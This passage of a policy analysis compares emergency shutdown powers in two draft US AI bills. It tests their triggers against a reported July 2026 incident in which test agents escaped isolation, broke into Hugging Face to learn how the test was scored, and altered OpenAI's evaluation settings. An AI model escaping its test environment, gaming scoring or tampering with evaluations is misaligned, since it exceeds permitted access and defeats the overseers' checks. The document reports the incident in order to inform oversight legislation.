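Under Section 8, the commerce secretary can start by issuing a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, before completing any technical assessment. The secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary explains in writing that the danger is too close to wait. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it.

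The table assumes that the developer waits until the last day to ask for a hearing and that officials also use all the time they have.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The secretary serves the provisional order |
| 3 | Deadline for sending it to four congressional committees |
| 10 | Deadline for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the secretary to rule |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
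| 135 | The final order lapses unless the secretary renews it |
| 225 | The first renewal lapses |
| 315 | The second renewal lapses |
| 405 | The third renewal lapses |

A final order requires a full written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, with facts and reasons. Each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. On this schedule, the secretary would have to make four findings to suspend a model for a year. There is no limit on the number of renewals, and neither the order nor its renewals require a vote in Congress.

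If the developer requests a hearing on day 1, the secretary must rule by day 31, and the provisional order lapses no later than seven days after the ruling. If the developer requests one on day 10, officials have only five days between the deadline for their ruling and the end of the order. If the developer doesn't request a hearing, the secretary can issue a final order from day 11.

The secretary cannot make an order final until there is a ruling on the hearing request, so the suspension ends if no ruling comes by day 45. The secretary may not then issue a second provisional order for the same activity unless the facts are materially different. Under the Kill Switch Act, by contrast, if the homeland security secretary does not answer a developer's petition within five days, the law treats the silence as a refusal and the order continues indefinitely.

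FRONTIER provides weaker independent review. The commerce secretary, or a hearing officer the secretary chooses, judges the secretary's own order. The government must show "adequate evidence", but a court cannot review a provisional order until a final one exists, unless the developer claims the law itself is unconstitutional. A secretary could therefore suspend a model for 45 days, let the order lapse and never have to defend the evidence in court. The Kill Switch Act lets a developer go to a federal appeals court immediately.

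A federal court in Washington can set aside a final order if the decision was arbitrary or unlawful. The court must set a schedule within ten days of receiving a case, but it has no deadline for deciding. The order stays in force while the case is pending unless the court suspends it.

The public would learn about an order later than Congress would. The secretary must publish final orders and renewals, with redactions for matters such as trade secrets and security, but need not publish provisional orders. A developer's customers would probably notice if a product were suspended, but they might never hear about an order that stopped a training run.

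### The only permitted route

Section 8 would be the "exclusive means" by which anyone in the federal government, including the president, could restrict a developer's work on a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. No other law could authorise such action unless it expressly referred to section 8. If officials acted without this authority, the developer could ignore them and ask a court to confirm that the action was unenforceable.

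The clause is meant to prevent the kind of improvisation that let the Treasury guarantee money market funds in 2008. Under a similar clause for finance, the Treasury would have had to use the procedure Congress had designed or not offer the guarantee. Clear prohibitions did constrain officials during that panic, so a clause like this would probably have some effect.

It would also make the 45-day limit harder to evade. Otherwise, a president could declare an emergency under another law and start again. The administration would also find it harder to control releases informally, because officials who held back a model for fear of an imminent catastrophe would have to issue an order giving their reasons.

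But the clause applies only to actions taken wholly or substantially on that one ground. Officials could say they were worried about foreign espionage, or about a serious danger that was not imminent, and rely on another law. The clause would also do little to help a developer that gave in to a telephone call from officials, and few companies will sue an administration that buys their products and decides on their next release.

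An exclusive procedure also has to cover every emergency that matters, but this one is directed at developers. An order binds a developer's affiliates and successors, and others who knowingly act with the developer. It extends to altered versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. But if outsiders are running a copy they downloaded or stole, the developer may have no way to shut it down. The clause would not stop officials from using other laws against those outsiders, but officials would have to find one that applies.

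### Testing the triggers on the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. OpenAI also reported that on July 19 five agents ran commands on its own research computers and changed evaluation settings, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

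Neither bill was law, or had even been introduced. Suppose both had been in force.

| Stage | Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Agents communicate without permission during the test | Probably no power, because of the testing exclusion | Possible, if officials foresee a very large harm |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Arguable: the attack was real, but it began in a test | Possible on the same condition, with stronger evidence |
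| Agents change settings on OpenAI's research computers | Arguable, for the same reason | Possible on the same condition |

How the Kill Switch Act would apply depends almost entirely on the words "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI could say that the whole episode took place during a structured test. The government could answer that the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left that environment. But the draft does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have a reasonable argument.

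A second difficulty is that the act covers companies that make the model in question available to others. If the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not yet offered to customers, the company's lawyers could argue that the act did not apply to that model.

If the government won both arguments, it would not need to show much damage, because it is enough that the agents pursued a goal OpenAI did not intend. Even so, the homeland security secretary could have acted only after the break-in, when an order could have prevented only a repetition. The order might have come much later, because a developer has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it.

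FRONTIER has no general exclusion for tests. It covers development and internal use, and it lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But finding out how a test is scored does not cause harm on the scale the bill requires, which is 50 people injured or $1 billion of property destroyed. Officials would have had to reason that agents able to break into one technology company could soon do the same to a power grid.

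Officials might have been entitled to act while the test was still running, before the break-in, if they thought the agents posed a material risk of disaster. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) describes this as the basis for emergency orders. Read literally, the definition requires the risk to be present, even if the harm is not. But a court might give "imminent" more weight and require some sign that the disaster was close.

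Officials would also have needed to know what was happening inside OpenAI. FRONTIER requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. It notes that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require no harm, and objects that the government could see a lot but act only on large events. Loss of control over a model is one of the four kinds, so officials would probably have received a report on the break-in within days. They would then have had to decide whether it was evidence of something a thousand times worse.

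Neither trigger clearly fits the most serious AI incident known to legislators when they introduced the bills, in which a system broke out of its developer's testing environment. A statement in the July release from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan called it "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". That is an argument for disclosure, and FRONTIER is better suited to disclosure than to an order to stop.

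A determined official could have acted under either bill before any argument over its wording, because a petition does not suspend a Kill Switch order and a court cannot ordinarily review a provisional FRONTIER order. Vague triggers therefore restrain cautious officials more than bold ones, much as the phrase "unusual and exigent circumstances" has done at the Fed.

A drafter could close the gap by excluding a test only while its effects stay inside the test environment. Ordinary safety research would remain exempt, and an escape would count as soon as it happened, however little damage it did. After the incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act and to have a committee consider the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

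### What carries over from finance

No American official has used a statutory power to halt a frontier model, so any comparison with financial rescues is inference. Some lessons from those rescues appear to apply well to AI, and others hardly at all.

Moral hazard, the main objection to standing rescue powers, is a weak objection to emergency powers over frontier AI. If anything, the prospect of being ordered to stop gives a developer a reason to be careful, because an order would cost it revenue and help its competitors. Developers might still take less care if they believe officials will catch whatever they miss, or might treat the absence of an order as a sign of approval.

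Concealment is a more serious problem. A developer that reports an escape gives officials the evidence for an order against it, so it has reason to describe the event as a routine test result. Banks avoid the Fed's discount window for a similar reason. The Kill Switch Act makes voluntary disclosure a factor in setting fines, which helps a little. Evaluators inside the companies, as in the SAFE AI Act, would help more because they would not depend on the developer's account.

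Abuse is a greater danger with emergency powers over AI than with those used in a financial crisis. An official who misuses a rescue power usually does someone a favour at the expense of taxpayers, who may never notice, whereas one who misuses an AI order can cripple a particular company, perhaps one that has criticised the president or competes with a friend. Even the threat of an order may be enough to intimidate a company. Both bills give the final decision to one cabinet member, whom the president can dismiss, and under the Kill Switch Act that person's order would never expire.

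Courts offer better protection against this than they did in 2008, because the target of an AI order suffers an obvious loss and has a strong reason to sue. The holders of Credit Suisse's cancelled bonds were in the same position, and they won in the first court to hear their case. Their victory is a reason to put AI powers in a statute before they are needed, and to let judges review an order sooner than FRONTIER would.

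After 2008, Congress barred the Fed from making emergency loans to individual firms, to prevent favouritism and rescues of badly run firms. The AI bills, by contrast, centre on action against individual firms. In AI, the danger may come from one model, and an order to the whole industry would stop safe models too. But if five developers had copied the same flawed method, the commerce secretary would have to justify the order for each of them and might face five hearings. A drafter could allow a joint order for a shared defect, which would also make the power harder to use against one disliked company.

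Needlessly suspending an AI model would cost more than needlessly lending to a bank. If the Fed lends to a bank that did not need help, it normally gets its money back with interest. A developer would not recover the revenue lost to a needless suspension, and neither bill provides compensation. If a model earns its developer $20 million a day, a 45-day suspension costs $900 million. If the feared disaster would do $50 billion of damage, and the losses of the model's users are ignored, the suspension is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of that disaster by at least 1.8 percentage points. On the first day, officials could not reliably tell a reduction of 1 point from a reduction of 3.

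The same developer would lose $20 million a day by obeying a FRONTIER order but pay at most $10 million a day in civil fines for a single violation. Because fines alone would not secure compliance, the bill also relies on court injunctions and on criminal penalties of up to ten years in prison for wilful violations.

However, some AI harms cannot be reversed. A developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already copied, whereas the Fed can correct a badly designed lending programme. The risk of irreversible harm strengthens the case for acting early on incomplete evidence, provided the first order lasts only a short time.

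Partial orders reduce the harm done by mistakes. FRONTIER would let the secretary restrict a model for particular users, uses or channels, or allow it to run only with stated safeguards. If an agent had attacked other companies' systems, officials might cut its internet access and leave the rest of the product alone. The bill requires the secretary to state in the order what would end it, and to respond within 14 days to a request to lift it.

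### A switch that works

A legal power to stop an AI model is useless if nobody can stop the model in practice, just as Silicon Valley Bank's right to borrow from the Fed helped little because the bank had not prepared to use it.

The AI Kill Switch Act deals with this directly. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down, as the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) explains. Under the draft, the homeland security secretary must make rules within 90 days of enactment requiring each covered company to be able to:

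- stop the model from producing outputs
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use
- shut it down completely

The secretary must also consider requiring companies to take graduated measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving essential services to a backup or an earlier version. The last option matters because a sudden shutdown could itself cause an emergency if hospitals or electricity networks depended on the model.

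The draft does not require shutdown drills. It provides for inspections after an order, which is too late to discover that a shutdown switch doesn't work. In July the agents communicated and changed settings without permission, so an untested control may not hold against a model trying to get around it. The draft lists sabotage of a shutdown among its triggers, but the main remedy would already have failed when that trigger was met. Regular tests, like the test borrowing that the Fed encourages, would reveal such problems before an emergency.

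Section 8 of FRONTIER has no equivalent requirement. An order under it must include a timeline for compliance, which presupposes that the developer can comply. Officials could combine the Kill Switch Act's technical duties with FRONTIER's expiry dates.

Both bills may still be too slow for the worst cases. Software can act in minutes, far faster than a bank run, and a secretary will not be able to consult two other officials in that time. In such an incident, the developer's own staff or automatic controls must act first. A government order would then keep the model off while investigators worked, or force a shutdown if the developer refused.

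### Legislating now or waiting

Chatham House, a London research institute, has found that crises mostly activate mechanisms that already exist. In American financial crises, too, existing powers were available much sooner than new laws. Even the Swiss decrees of 2023 drew on a lending backstop that the government had already designed. Draft bills are useful in the same way, because if an AI disaster happened tomorrow, Congress could start from several texts instead of three pages written over a weekend.

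There is still a reasonable case for waiting. Legislators do not know what an AI emergency will look like, and a trigger based on the last incident may not cover the next. The Fed had decades of experience with bank runs when Congress revised its powers, whereas AI regulators would be learning as they went. A power enacted in a hurry could also stay in force for decades, as emergency declarations from 1979 have done, and be used by an administration that its drafters never imagined. Companies that now share information voluntarily might share less once it could be used to shut them down.

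Careful drafting can meet some of these objections. An early expiry date for the whole law would force Congress to reconsider it once it knew more, although the power might then lapse just before a crisis, as a Japanese banking law did in 2008. A requirement for shutdown capability does not depend on predicting the emergency and gives officials no new discretion to halt a particular company, so a cautious Congress could enact that part first.

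The risk of abuse can also be an argument for a statute as well as against one. The administration reportedly already decides which models may be released, without stated criteria, a deadline or a hearing. Compared with that practice, a law like FRONTIER would restrain officials as well as empower them, although it would greatly increase state power if the government otherwise left developers alone.

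The July break-in moved Congress less than the market fall of September 2008 did. In 2008 the House reversed its vote on the rescue law within four days, but more than four months after the break-in, the AI bills were still drafts or awaiting votes. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.
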